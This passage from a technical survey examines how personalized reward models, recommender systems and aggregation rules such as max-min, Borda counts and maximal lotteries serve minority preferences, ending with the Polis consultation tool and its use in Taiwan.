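On PRISM, the groups around these prototypes range from 18 to 930 comparisons, with a median of 105. P-GenRM predicted 65.32% of all comparisons correctly, and its average accuracy was 65.21% when all prototypes were weighted equally. The two averages would differ more if accuracy depended strongly on group size. A pooled model with 70 billion parameters averaged 63.4% over comparisons and 60.6% over prototypes, so it did worse in the smaller groups.

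This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that P-GenRM serves every small group well. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 75% across prototypes, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Chance alone would produce about that much variation, because the standard error for a group of 105 comparisons is nearly 5 points. For a group of 18 it is 11 points, which is too large to tell whether P-GenRM serves such a group well. The groups are also based on the model's own descriptions of what people want. If a description is wrong, P-GenRM places the person in whichever group that description resembles.

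Zhang and colleagues also tested how much a person's score should depend on similar people. On PRISM, averaging 16 scores based on the user's own choices gave an accuracy of 66.7%. Adding eight scores based on similar users raised this to 68.1%, but adding 16 lowered it to 64.6%. Using eight scores from similar users alone gave only 57.7%, so even people near the same prototype are evidently poor substitutes for one another. Relying heavily on similar users may harm members of a small group even more, since their nearest neighbours are likely to be less similar to them.

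### Why average accuracy hides the loss

Zhang and colleagues chose 50 prototypes partly because accuracy stopped improving beyond that number. But average accuracy is a poor guide to whether small groups need more prototypes. If another prototype raised accuracy for the group of 18 from 60% to 100%, the average over all comparisons would rise by only 0.1 points.

The same arithmetic lets gains for one group offset losses for another. If 15% of users are in the minority, a gain of one point for the majority offsets a loss of more than five points for the minority. A developer who chooses the model with the best average will accept that exchange without noticing it.

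Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, measured how large such gaps can be. They simulated 100 users with PersonalLLM, almost all close to a single pure type. For each user they calculated how often the other 99 would make the same choices, and labelled the 15 users with the lowest agreement as the minority. Their other dataset, DSP, has answers in five styles. Of its 500 simulated users, 60% prefer an academic style, 25% prefer a business style, and 5% prefer each of the three minority styles. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly.

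| Method | PersonalLLM, all | Minority | Majority | DSP, all | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 83.2 | 56.7 | 87.9 | 71.7 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| VPL | 81.3 | 50.3 | 86.7 | 70.2 | 30.9 | 77.2 |
| GPO | 80.6 | 34.0 | 88.8 | 71.6 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
| P-RLHF | 86.5 | 70.3 | 89.3 | 77.1 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| P-RLHF, more weight on minority | 87.6 | 73.3 | 90.1 | 75.8 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| PAFO | 88.7 | 75.0 | 91.1 | 78.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

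A model that can in principle represent each user's taste doesn't necessarily learn the unusual ones. GPO, which learns to predict preferences from a few examples, is the clearest case. On PersonalLLM, its overall accuracy is less than three points below the pooled model's, and its accuracy for the majority is slightly higher, but its accuracy for the minority is 23 points lower and worse than guessing. On DSP, VPL performs almost exactly like the pooled model for every group, as it would if its latent vector no longer affected its predictions.

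### Training for groups with little data

PAFO tries to help the minority without harming the majority:

1. Train a personalized model on everyone. Most of the data come from the majority, so this model becomes the majority's specialist.
2. Continue training copies of it on the data of each minority group, which produces a specialist for each.
3. Train a single final model to predict the recorded choices and also to match the gap between two answers' scores that the relevant specialist gives.

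The final model receives the user's identity and some past choices, but no group label. Developers therefore need group labels only during training.

On PersonalLLM, a specialist model trained further on the minority's choices became more accurate for the minority, rising from 70.3% to 86.7%, but less accurate for the majority, falling from 89.3% to 74.5%. On DSP, the specialist's accuracy for the majority fell to 49.4%. The problem therefore isn't simply a lack of data. PAFO keeps 29% of the specialist's gain for the minority on PersonalLLM and 37% on DSP, with no loss to the majority compared with P-RLHF.

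PAFO's advantage over giving the minority more weight is less certain. On PersonalLLM, PAFO correctly predicted 225 of the minority's 300 test comparisons, and the weighted version predicted 220. The advantage on DSP is more convincing because the weighted version also lost two points for the majority. But all users in both datasets are simulated. With real people, developers would first have to find out who is in the minority, which requires many people to judge the same answers.

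### Unusual tastes or strict ratings

In *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025) looked for a minority among real people, using 1,300 conversations in which one person gave another emotional support. The person seeking help rated the supporter's messages from one to five stars. Users count as the minority if no more than 60% of their ratings were four or five stars, and these users account for 18.6% of the conversations.

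To find such groups without labels, the researchers trained two copies of a language model. They assigned each user to the copy that gave that user's dialogues a higher probability, trained each copy on its users' dialogues, and repeated the two steps. This resembles k-means, with language models in place of cluster centres.

The results are F1 scores on validation data. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the target cases and raises few false alarms. In the most accurate version, F1 for detecting low ratings rose from 0.29 to 0.80 in the minority but fell from 0.21 to 0.08 in the majority. Overall, weighted F1 rose from 0.74 to 0.86.

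Much of this improvement may come from learning which users tend to give low ratings. The reported scores imply that about 60% to 70% of the minority's ratings were low, so a model that always predicted a low rating would reach an F1 of 0.75 to 0.82. The decline for the majority is also consistent with this explanation, because a dissatisfied person in a mostly satisfied group becomes harder to detect.

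It is also doubtful that this minority has different tastes. Fu and colleagues report that the minority gave high ratings to 44% of messages that focused on feelings and 33% of those that focused on information or advice, compared with 94% and 91% for the majority. In both groups, the odds of a high rating are about 1.6 times as high for messages about feelings, although the gap in percentage points looks much larger in the minority because the majority's ratings have little room to rise. Both groups may therefore want the same kind of support, and the minority may rate more strictly or have talked to less helpful supporters.

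Two groups may also be too few. When Fu and colleagues divided the minority into 20 subgroups, weighted F1 ranged from 0.20 to 1.00. Most of these subgroups have fewer than ten members, so each subgroup's score means little, but the researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't model some of them well.

### What the recommender baseline leaves out

Recommender systems offer evidence from the recorded behaviour of thousands of people. The usual baseline predicts user u's rating of item i as

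μ + b_u + b_i,

where μ is the average of all ratings, b_u is how generously this user rates compared with others, and b_i is how much better or worse than average people rate this item. If the average is 3.5 stars, a strict user with an offset of −0.4 and a popular film with an offset of 0.8 give a prediction of 3.9. Systems normally apply shrinkage to the offsets of users and films with few ratings.

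The baseline is a typical-person model that lets each person differ from the average in only one way, by an offset that is the same for every film. The offset doesn't change the order of a user's predicted ratings, so everyone gets the same ranking. Suppose a hundred viewers are equally generous overall, and ninety give a horror film two stars while ten give it five. The baseline predicts 2.3 stars for all of them, so it would rarely recommend the film to the ten who love it.

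Matrix factorization and neural recommenders add personal tastes to this baseline. They learn those tastes from users who behave alike, so they work better for people who resemble many others.

### Mainstream bias

Zhu and Caverlee found that conventional recommenders serve people with unusual tastes much worse than others, and called this mainstream bias (*Fighting Mainstream Bias in Recommender Systems via Local Fine Tuning*, 2022). Pan, Zhu and colleagues adopted their measure of it in *Countering Mainstream Bias via End-to-End Adaptive Local Learning* (2024). They compared every pair of users' item lists by dividing the number of items on both lists by the number on at least one. A user's mainstream score is their average similarity to all other users. They then split users into five equal groups by score.

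The table shows results for 6,040 MovieLens users. The measure, NDCG@20, is higher when a list of 20 recommendations includes films the user watched, especially near the top, and a perfect list scores 1.

| Method | Least mainstream fifth | Middle fifth | Most mainstream fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultVAE, one model for all | 0.235 | 0.299 | 0.455 |
| WL, more weight on unusual users | 0.245 | 0.297 | 0.453 |
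| LOCA, models built around selected users | 0.255 | 0.297 | 0.462 |
| LFT, local fine-tuning | 0.271 | 0.307 | 0.466 |
| TALL, blended experts | 0.275 | 0.311 | 0.473 |

When a single model served all users, the most mainstream users got recommendations almost twice as good as the least mainstream. Part of this gap may come from how much people watch rather than what they like. Someone who has watched only a few films has few in common with anyone else, so they get a low mainstream score even if their taste is ordinary. The recommender also has less data about them.

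Zhu and Caverlee's WL method keeps one model and gives unusual users more weight in training, which helped only slightly. Their LFT method starts with a model trained on everyone and adapts it to each user with data from similar people. This helped much more, and mainstream users gained as well, because data from people with very different tastes can make a model less accurate for mainstream users too.

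TALL, by Pan and colleagues, computes a user's recommendations as a weighted average of several expert models' outputs. The weights are positive, sum to one, and are higher for experts that predict that user well. A mixture of extreme types uses the same formula, but nothing in TALL makes the experts extreme.

TALL also gives more weight to users for whom the model is still improving, to correct for differences in how fast it learns each user's tastes. When Pan and colleagues trained an ordinary recommender, accuracy peaked after about 60 passes through the data for the most mainstream users, but after nearly 300 for the least mainstream. A developer who stops training when average accuracy peaks may therefore stop too early for unusual users, even if the model could represent their tastes.

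Pan and colleagues aim to raise the scores of the worst-served users, as max-min training does, not to equalize all users' scores. On MovieLens, the gap between the top and bottom fifths narrowed from 0.219 to 0.199. On the other two datasets, Yelp reviews and Amazon music purchases, the least mainstream users also gained, but the gap widened because the most mainstream users gained more.

All these methods except LOCA were designed around unusual users. *Leave No User Behind* (2021) argues against relying on a particular definition of who is mainstream, and proposes a method that doesn't divide users into groups. A second network has to reconstruct every user's properties, which discourages the recommender from discarding what is distinctive about them. *Mitigating Mainstream Bias in Recommendation* (2023) replies that developers need to consider explicitly how mainstream each user is to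 be sure of removing the bias. Even if a method doesn't use groups in training, its developers need some measure of how mainstream users are to check whether it worked.

### Prototypes in recommender systems

*ProtoMF* (Melchiorre, Rekabsaz and colleagues, 2022) describes users by their similarity to a set of user prototypes, and items by their similarity to a set of item prototypes. The similarities are never negative but don't have to sum to one, so a user isn't strictly a blend of prototypes. Melchiorre and colleagues report that ProtoMF recommends more accurately than comparable methods, and that its prototypes can reveal biases, such as gender bias, in what the model has learned. *UIPC-MF* (Pan and Soo, 2023) added learned connections between user and item prototypes and outperformed earlier prototype methods on three datasets.

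ProtoMF's prototypes tend towards typical users rather than extreme ones. One term in its training objective pulls each prototype towards the user most like it, so no prototype should end up far from every user. Another term pulls each user and their nearest prototype together. Because that term is an average over all users, placing prototypes near many users improves the objective more than placing one near a few.

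Moradi, Neophytou and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Cultural Diversity in Prototype-based Recommender Systems*, found a similar problem with items. In ProtoMF's map of songs, the prototypes clustered around music from the United States, far from music by artists from less represented countries such as the Netherlands. Moradi and colleagues changed the model to describe each user and item only by its nearest prototypes and to penalize prototypes that point in similar directions.

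Across four datasets, these changes improved the average rank of the least popular items by 27% and raised accuracy by 2%. But bringing obscure items forward did little for underrepresented countries, whose items improved in average rank by only 2%. The choice of settings mattered more. On MovieLens, a version that applied both changes ranked films from underrepresented countries 18% better than the most accurate version did. The share of users who found a film they wanted in the top ten was only slightly lower, at 65.7% compared with 66.0%.

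These results concern products rather than people. *Leave No User Behind* points out that measuring a bias towards popular items doesn't show how well a system serves different groups of users. For example, a recommender could show everyone more Japanese films and still fail the people who want them most.

### Small interests within one person

A person can also have minority tastes. Suppose 70% of the films someone watches are romances and 30% are action films. If a recommendation system fills every place on a list with the kind of film this person is most likely to watch next, the whole list will be romances. The person's interest in action films disappears, as a minority's preference does under a majority vote.

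Calibrated recommendation, which Harald Steck put on its present footing in 2018, tries to keep the proportions of a list close to those of the user's history. A common penalty is

Σ_g p_g ln(p_g / q_g),

where p_g is the share of genre g in the history and q_g its share in the list. A list with 70% romances and 30% action films has a penalty of zero. With 90% romances the penalty is 0.15, and with 50% it is 0.08, although both lists are wrong by 20 points. The formula is therefore harder on a list that neglects the smaller interest than on one that exaggerates it. If a genre is missing altogether, the penalty is infinite, so in practice developers mix a little of the history into q_g.

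*Calibrated Recommendations* (Da Silva and Jannach, 2025) reviews 53 papers on calibration. Some build calibration into the recommender, and others reorder its list afterwards. Most of the papers deal with films and music, and few study systems in live use, so there is little evidence about whether calibration makes people more satisfied.

*Understanding Distribution Structure on Calibrated Recommendation Systems* (2025) notes that earlier research on calibration hadn't examined whether users' mixtures of interests form coherent groups, and sets out to do so. Calibration works on one person at a time and depends on the catalogue's categories. If ten viewers love slow, quiet horror films and the catalogue has only one horror category, their lists can contain the right share of horror and still consist entirely of films they dislike.

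## Turning a description of people into one decision

A film service can show each viewer a different list, but a company that sets one default style for its assistant needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one decision or ranking. Some rules use only the average person's preferences, so their results don't depend on how a model describes the variation around that average. Others depend on how far apart people's preferences are, or on which types the model lists.

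### When only the average person matters

Suppose again that an answer's reward for a person falls with the squared distance to that person's favourite. For any answer x,

average of ‖x − θ_i‖² = ‖x − μ‖² + V,

where V is the average squared distance between people and μ, which is 10.53 in the running example. V is the same for every answer, so the answer with the best average reward is always μ, here (4.1, 2.6).

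Something similar happens when rewards are linear in people's coordinates, as in PReF. The average of z_i · φ(x) is z̄ · φ(x), where z̄ is the average of people's coordinates z_i. The answer with the highest average reward is therefore the one that a person with average coordinates would choose.

Exact versions of all three descriptions have the same μ, so they lead to the same choice. Even a poor description can have the correct μ. K-means with two clusters merges Q and R at (7.25, 3.5), but the average of everyone's cluster centre is still (4.1, 2.6). Shrinking each person's estimate halfway to the average doesn't change the average either. A developer who only wants the best average reward therefore gains nothing here from a richer description.

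This depends on the distances being squared. If rewards fall with plain distance, the best average reward is at (2, 2), P's favourite. A small step away from there lowers the reward of each of the sixty people in P by the full length of the step, and raises the reward of each of the other forty by at most that much. Knowing only μ isn't enough to find this point.

### Max-min over types

The max-min rule chooses the answer that is best for whoever is worst off. With P, Q and R as the types, that answer is (5, 4.25), which is 3.75 units from each of them.

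| Answer | Rule that selects it | Distance from P | From Q | From R | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | Majority vote | 0 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
| (4.1, 2.6) | Best average reward | 2.2 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| (5, 4.25) | Max-min over types | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 14.1 |

The max-min answer doesn't depend on the size of the groups. If R were one person instead of ten, the answer would still be (5, 4.25), and accommodating that one person would still leave sixty people 3.75 units from what they want.

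One advantage of using extreme types with this rule is that protecting the types also protects everyone inside the triangle, including the five people at (4, 3), whom no type represents. This is because a blend of P, Q and R is never further from an answer than the furthest of the three types. But the quality of the result depends on the list of types, as the next table shows.

| Change to the model | Max-min answer | Distance from P | From Q | From R |
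|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 4.25) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Merge Q and R at (7.25, 3.5) | (4.6, 2.8) | 2.7 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Add a stray respondent at (10, 10) as a type | (6, 6) | 5.7 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Use prototypes at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 10) | (5, 3.75) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Shrink all three groups halfway to the average | (4.6, 3.4) | 2.9 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Add two points to all of R's scores | (5, 2.6) | 3.1 | 3.1 | 5.4 |

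Merging types hides R, and one person who misread the scale can pull the answer away from what everybody else prefers. The prototypes in the fourth row fit the hundred people perfectly, so the predictions don't change, but the rule now protects three prototypes instead of real people. Shrinkage doesn't affect the best average answer, but it makes R look less unusual and so weakens its claim.

The last row is the most awkward. Adding such a constant changes none of R's predicted choices, so pairwise data can't reveal it. But it can change which answer max-min picks, because that rule compares how well off different groups are. It doesn't affect which answer averaging picks, because it raises every answer's average equally.

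Splitting a type can also change the decision. If P is divided over formality, as in the earlier example, listing the two halves separately moves the max-min answer to about (4.5, 4.0), closer to P. The effect is cruder if a developer averages the types with equal weight. With three types, that average is (5, 4), and the ten people in R count as much as the sixty in P. Listing P twice moves the average to (4.25, 3.5), although nobody's preferences have changed.

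### Max-min training for chatbots

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply this rule to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot to give answers that a reward model scores highly. They first prove that a system trained on everyone's pooled choices falls short of a group's ideal system by at least a constant times ε(1 − η). Here η is the group's share of the population, and ε measures how much further its choices are from some reference group's than any other group's are. The bound is highest for small groups with distinctive tastes.

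Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result. But no single system can be ideal for groups that want opposite things, and max-min training also produces a single system. It can only change who bears the shortfall. It works like this:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each person to the reward model that makes their recorded choices most probable, retrain each model on its own people, and repeat until the assignments settle.
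3. Find the group whose reward is lowest under the current chatbot.
4. Adjust the chatbot to raise that group's reward, with a penalty for moving far from the original chatbot, and return to step 3.

In a small test with film reviews, 80% of simulated users wanted positive text and 20% wanted short text. Pooled training produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because neither group cared about what the other wanted, so one review could please both, whereas no answer pleases both P and Q.

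In a larger test, GPT-4 played users from pairs of groups, A and B, with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, a pooled reward model predicted 67% of group A's choices and 70% of group B's. When group A was ten times as large (10:1), it predicted 72% and 42%. The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained chatbot's answers to the original chatbot's, first for group A and then for group B.

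| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Max-min | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |

The 1:1 row is the fairer comparison, since the max-min reward models also learned from evenly divided users. Max-min leads it by one to eight points. The test used only 50 prompts, so each lead is weak evidence on its own, but max-min is ahead in all six comparisons.

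### When the worst-off group is small

An even split between groups avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is learning what a small group wants. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review test with smaller minorities and found that MaxMin-RLHF served a minority worse the smaller it was. The minority's results came near the majority's only when its share reached about 20%. MaxMin-RLHF gives priority to the worst-off group, but it relies on a reward model trained only on that group's few answers.

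Their own method applies LoRe's formula to groups instead of individuals, so everyone's answers help train the shared components. The table gives the minority's average score in two tests, on film reviews and school mathematics problems.

| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
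| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Max-min training with the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics, so both methods still had considerable room to improve. Sharing helped most when the minority was tiny but did harm on mathematics once the minority reached 15%, which is the usual trade-off when a small group borrows data from others. However, MaxMin's mathematics score was lower with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, so something besides group size also affected the results.

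The blend formula itself probably did not produce the gains. With two groups and at least two components, each component can be one group's whole reward, as in MaxMin-RLHF. The formula therefore allows any pair of group rewards, and the improvement probably came from how the shared layer trains. The researchers also gave the groups some preferences in common, with both valuing short reviews to some extent and both valuing correct solutions.

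Mukherjee and colleagues prove an error bound for each group that shrinks as the whole dataset grows, whatever the group's own size. This seems too optimistic, because although other groups' answers can improve the components, a group's weights on them can be learned only from that group's own answers.

### Pooled training works like a Borda count

Developers use an aggregation rule even when they don't choose one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a pooled Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, not by people's average reward, when the data compare every pair of answers equally often. An answer's Borda count is the average share of votes it wins against the others. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, treat this as one case of a wider pattern in which training objectives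 act as voting rules that nobody openly chose.

Votes leave out how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose including the information makes 80% of students worse off by one point each and the other 20% better off by ten points each. The average gain is 1.2 points, but if everyone votes for what suits them, 80% vote against the information and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

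A Borda count also depends on which other answers are in the data. Suppose everyone in the running example always picks the answer closer to their favourite, and people with no preference split evenly. P's answer at (2, 2) beats Q's at (8, 2) by 65% to 35%. Now suppose the data also include two slightly worse versions of Q's answer, at (8.5, 2) and (9, 2). P's answer gets 70% against each of these, so its Borda count is the average of 65, 70 and 70, or 68%. Q's answer gets 35% against P's but 100% against each of the worse versions, for an average of 78%. The pooled model now ranks Q's answer first, although P's answer beats every other answer and has the highest average reward of the four.

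Pooled training does rank answers by average reward if, roughly, people's departures from an answer's average reward are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same distribution for every answer. Tastes like P's and Q's violate independence, because someone who likes one direct answer will probably like the next. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that a Borda count gives people a reason to misreport their preferences.

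Distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of possible scores. One version outputs a mean and a variance, and another assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. A wide range suggests that the score depends on something missing from the data, such as who is judging. Its developers tested the method on Anthropic HH, where raters judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. When they trained the mean-and-variance version on only one kind of comparison, differences between answers accounted for 89% or 77% of the variation in scores, depending on the kind. When they combined the two kinds without labels, the figure fell to 53%.

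Developers can then rank answers by the bottom of the range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data ranked the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. The second version did so 13% of the time when the researchers ranked answers by the score at the lowest 1% of each range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

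The ranges show how much people disagree about an answer, but not who disagrees. P's favourite and Q's favourite would both get wide ranges, and the model would not show that the people who like one dislike the other.

### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery assigns a probability to each available answer. If we draw an answer at random with these probabilities, no rival answer or mix of answers wins more than half the votes against it on average. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends a version of this for comparing chatbots. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) uses the same principle to train one.

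Adding inferior copies of an answer doesn't change such a lottery. In the example above, P's answer beats every other answer, so it gets a probability of 100% with or without the two extra versions of Q's answer. But a maximal lottery can also hide disagreement, because an answer that beats each rival by only 51% to 49% still gets all the probability. The result then doesn't show the preferences of the other 49% of people.

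The lottery divides its probability among several options when majority preferences form a cycle. Khalaf and colleagues give an example with three chatbots. English speakers prefer the first to the second and third, and the second to the third, each time by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer the third to the first by the same margin. If English speakers make up 51% of users, the first chatbot beats both others and is chosen 100% of the time. At 49%, the third narrowly beats the first, which creates a cycle, and each of those two is chosen about 49.5% of the time. A small change in who votes can therefore change the probabilities substantially.

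Khalaf and colleagues propose robust lotteries, which maximize the lowest win rate over a range of possible mixes of groups. They tested these on votes from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, and grouped the votes by language. The ordinary lottery put all the probability on one 2025 model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most cautious robust lottery split it among four models, which raised the win rate in the worst-served groups and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones. Like max-min over types, the method protects only groups that someone has listed.

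### How much average benefit a rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far a rule based on votes can fall short of the best achievable average benefit. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of that best average to the average the rule achieves, so a distortion of 1 is perfect. Each person values each answer between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, where β again measures how sharply people respond to a gap in value.

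If each person makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

even with unlimited people. This is about 1.1 when β is 1 and 2.5 when β is 5.

The proof uses a small group with strong preferences. Suppose β = 5 and 5% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the other 95% value the special answer at 0 and the others at about 0.021. The small group nearly always chooses the special answer, and everyone else chooses almost at random, leaning slightly against it. These effects cancel, so every pair of answers splits the vote 50:50. The special answer has an average value of 0.05, compared with about 0.02 for the others, but the votes don't distinguish it from them, so a rule has little chance of finding it when there are many answers.

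NLHF achieves the lowest possible distortion in all the settings that Gölz and colleagues study. A Borda count, and so pooled RLHF, has a distortion of roughly β or more when β is large, which is about twice that of NLHF. If the chatbot must also stay close to its original behaviour, as is usual in practice, the distortion of pooled RLHF can grow exponentially with β. These figures are worst cases, so they don't measure how much an actual chatbot loses.

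The lower bound applies when developers can't tell which votes came from the same person. If each person answers several questions and the data record who gave which answers, developers can identify the people who repeatedly choose the special answer. A description of individual differences can then help to find the best average answer, if developers fit it before they pool the votes.

### Different answers for different groups

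Some of the conflict disappears if a system can give different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) give a simple case in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, with two equally large types of people who each value their own answer at 1 and the other type's at 0. Giving everyone the same answer, or the same lottery over answers, yields an average value of 0.5, while giving each type its own answer yields 1.

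Their method trains one system that takes into account which groups, possibly overlapping, a user belongs to. With enough data, it guarantees every group on a list fixed in advance a distortion as low as NLHF achieves for the whole population. Each group's results are compared with the best fixed choice for that group. The data needed grows slowly with the number of groups and is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

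In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. This means the best fixed choice for that group would have been 8% better than what it got, compared with 28% better under NLHF. The guarantee is stronger for groups whose members agree, so it helps to define groups by taste as well as by age or nationality.

### Keeping several reward models

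Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, preserve disagreement between people without needing to know who belongs to which group. They train a small set of reward models and give each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that prefer one answer equals the share of people who prefer it. In the running example, reward models for P, Q and R with weights of 60%, 30% and 10% would be pairwise calibrated.

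The researchers build the set one model at a time, training each new model on the errors that remain. This requires several people's votes on the same pair, but most datasets record only the majority's choice. On four datasets, two to four models matched the votes better than any single model that always picks the majority's choice could, and the improvement tapered off at about six models. That comparison leaves out a single model that predicts probabilities, which can also match a 70:30 vote. The set's advantage is that each model represents a consistent point of view and can be used to train its own chatbot.

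Many different sets of models fit the same votes, so the models needn't correspond to real groups. A set can also leave out small groups. If we remove R's model and rescale the other two weights, no predicted vote share changes by more than ten percentage points, and the average squared error is at most 0.01. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can discard the models that disagree most with the population and lose little calibration. They intend this to protect against extreme views, but it may also remove the only model that represents a harmless minority.

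A calibrated set still needs a rule for producing answers, and they suggest three:

- Show the user one answer from each chatbot, or combine them into a statement that all sides can accept, which resembles what the public systems Polis and Community Notes look for.
- Let users choose the chatbot that suits them.
- Pick a chatbot at random according to the weights.

Random selection preserves variety across answers but serves individuals poorly. In the running example, people would get their own group's answer only 46% of the time. The average squared distance between people and the answers they received would be 21.1, exactly twice what it would be if everyone got (4.1, 2.6).

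### Offering several answers

A system that shows users several answers at once doesn't have to guess who is asking. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, study a system that offers k answers and lets each user take the best. They prove that it can guarantee that at least k/(k + 1) of users, on average, like one of its answers at least as much as any single rival answer. No system with k answers can guarantee more in general. The guaranteed share is 50% with one answer, 75% with three, and 90% with nine.

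The proof uses a game in which k + 1 players each submit an answer, and the player whose answer the user likes best wins. Suppose all the players draw their answers from the same probability distribution, and no player could win more often by switching to a different one. By symmetry, each player wins 1/(k + 1) of the time. A rival who replaces one player wins at most that often, so the user's favourite is among the other k answers at least k/(k + 1) of the time. A developer can therefore train an ordinary system that gives one answer and sample from it k times.

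Sampling repeatedly from an NLHF system may not help. If one answer beats all others, the system gives that answer every time, and in the worst case the guarantee stays at about 50% however many samples users see. Training has to account for users seeing several answers.

Even then, the guarantee protects small groups only if the list is long. With three answers, a system can ignore any group that makes up a quarter of the population or less. R, at 10%, is not protected until the list has ten answers, although a developer who knew about P, Q and R could please everyone with three. Few people want to read ten replies to one question. Cai and Zheng suggest that a small model could choose among them using the user's characteristics and past behaviour. That model would again have to represent how the user differs from other people.

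## Two public systems that look for agreement across groups

Making one decision for everyone is easier if people on all sides already accept something. Polis, an open-source tool for public consultations, looks for agreement on statements that participants write. It sorts people into groups and measures support within each one. Community Notes, on the social network X, looks for agreement on corrections that volunteers write for misleading posts. It places everyone on a single continuous dimension instead of sorting them into groups.

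### How Polis scores a statement

In a Polis conversation, participants see short statements one at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit statements for others to vote on. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software processes the votes:

1. Put the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, with agree as 1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Leave out people with fewer than seven votes.
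2. Fill each empty cell with the average vote on that statement.
3. Reduce the table to a two-dimensional map with principal component analysis. The averages from step 2 pull people with few votes towards the centre, so multiply each person's distance from it by √(C/C_p), where C is the number of statements and C_p is how many that person voted on.
4. Divide the people on the map into groups with k-means. Try two, three, four and five groups, and keep the number that separates people best.
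5. Calculate how much support each statement has across the groups.

The last step uses a measure called group-informed consensus. If N_g members of group g voted on a statement and A_g of them agreed, its score is

Π_g (A_g + 1) / (N_g + 2),

which multiplies together the estimated share of supporters in each group. The added 1 and 2 pull small groups' shares towards one half, a form of shrinkage.

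Suppose everyone in P and Q agrees that an assistant should leave out warnings, and everyone in R disagrees. A second statement, that the assistant should name its sources, has 70% support in every group.

| Statement | Overall support | P | Q | R | Score, three groups | Score, Q and R merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out warnings | 90% | 61/62 | 31/32 | 1/12 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Name sources | 70% | 43/62 | 22/32 | 8/12 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

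With three groups, R's ten members can hold down the score of a statement that 90% of people support. The Computational Democracy Project, the organization behind Polis, describes this as the measure's purpose on its page *Group Informed Consensus*. But R can do this only if Polis identifies it as a group. If Polis merges Q and R, the statement about warnings comes out ahead.

### Uber in Taiwan

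Polis's best-known use was a 2015 consultation on how Taiwan should regulate Uber. It was part of vTaiwan, a process that volunteer programmers and activists set up for national policy questions. The organizers invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers, passengers and the general public, and nearly 2,000 people took part. After moderation and the seven-vote rule, 1,238 people and 98 statements remained.

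Polis found one group in favour of Uber and one against it. The groups disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough, but both supported fair regulation and compulsory liability insurance for drivers. The wording of statements also affected agreement. Uber's opponents rejected the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners, but they didn't dispute that taxi services could improve.

Small and colleagues, who helped develop Polis, report that its use in government has directly affected legislation. The Uber consultation shows that Polis can find common ground in a heated dispute, although it did not compare Polis with another method. The map's two dimensions captured only 22% and 6% of the variation in votes, so people who looked close together could still disagree about many statements.

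vTaiwan later used Polis for a consultation on AI regulation. According to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), that consultation produced five opinion groups, and its results guided a workshop where people met in person.

### A constitution for a chatbot

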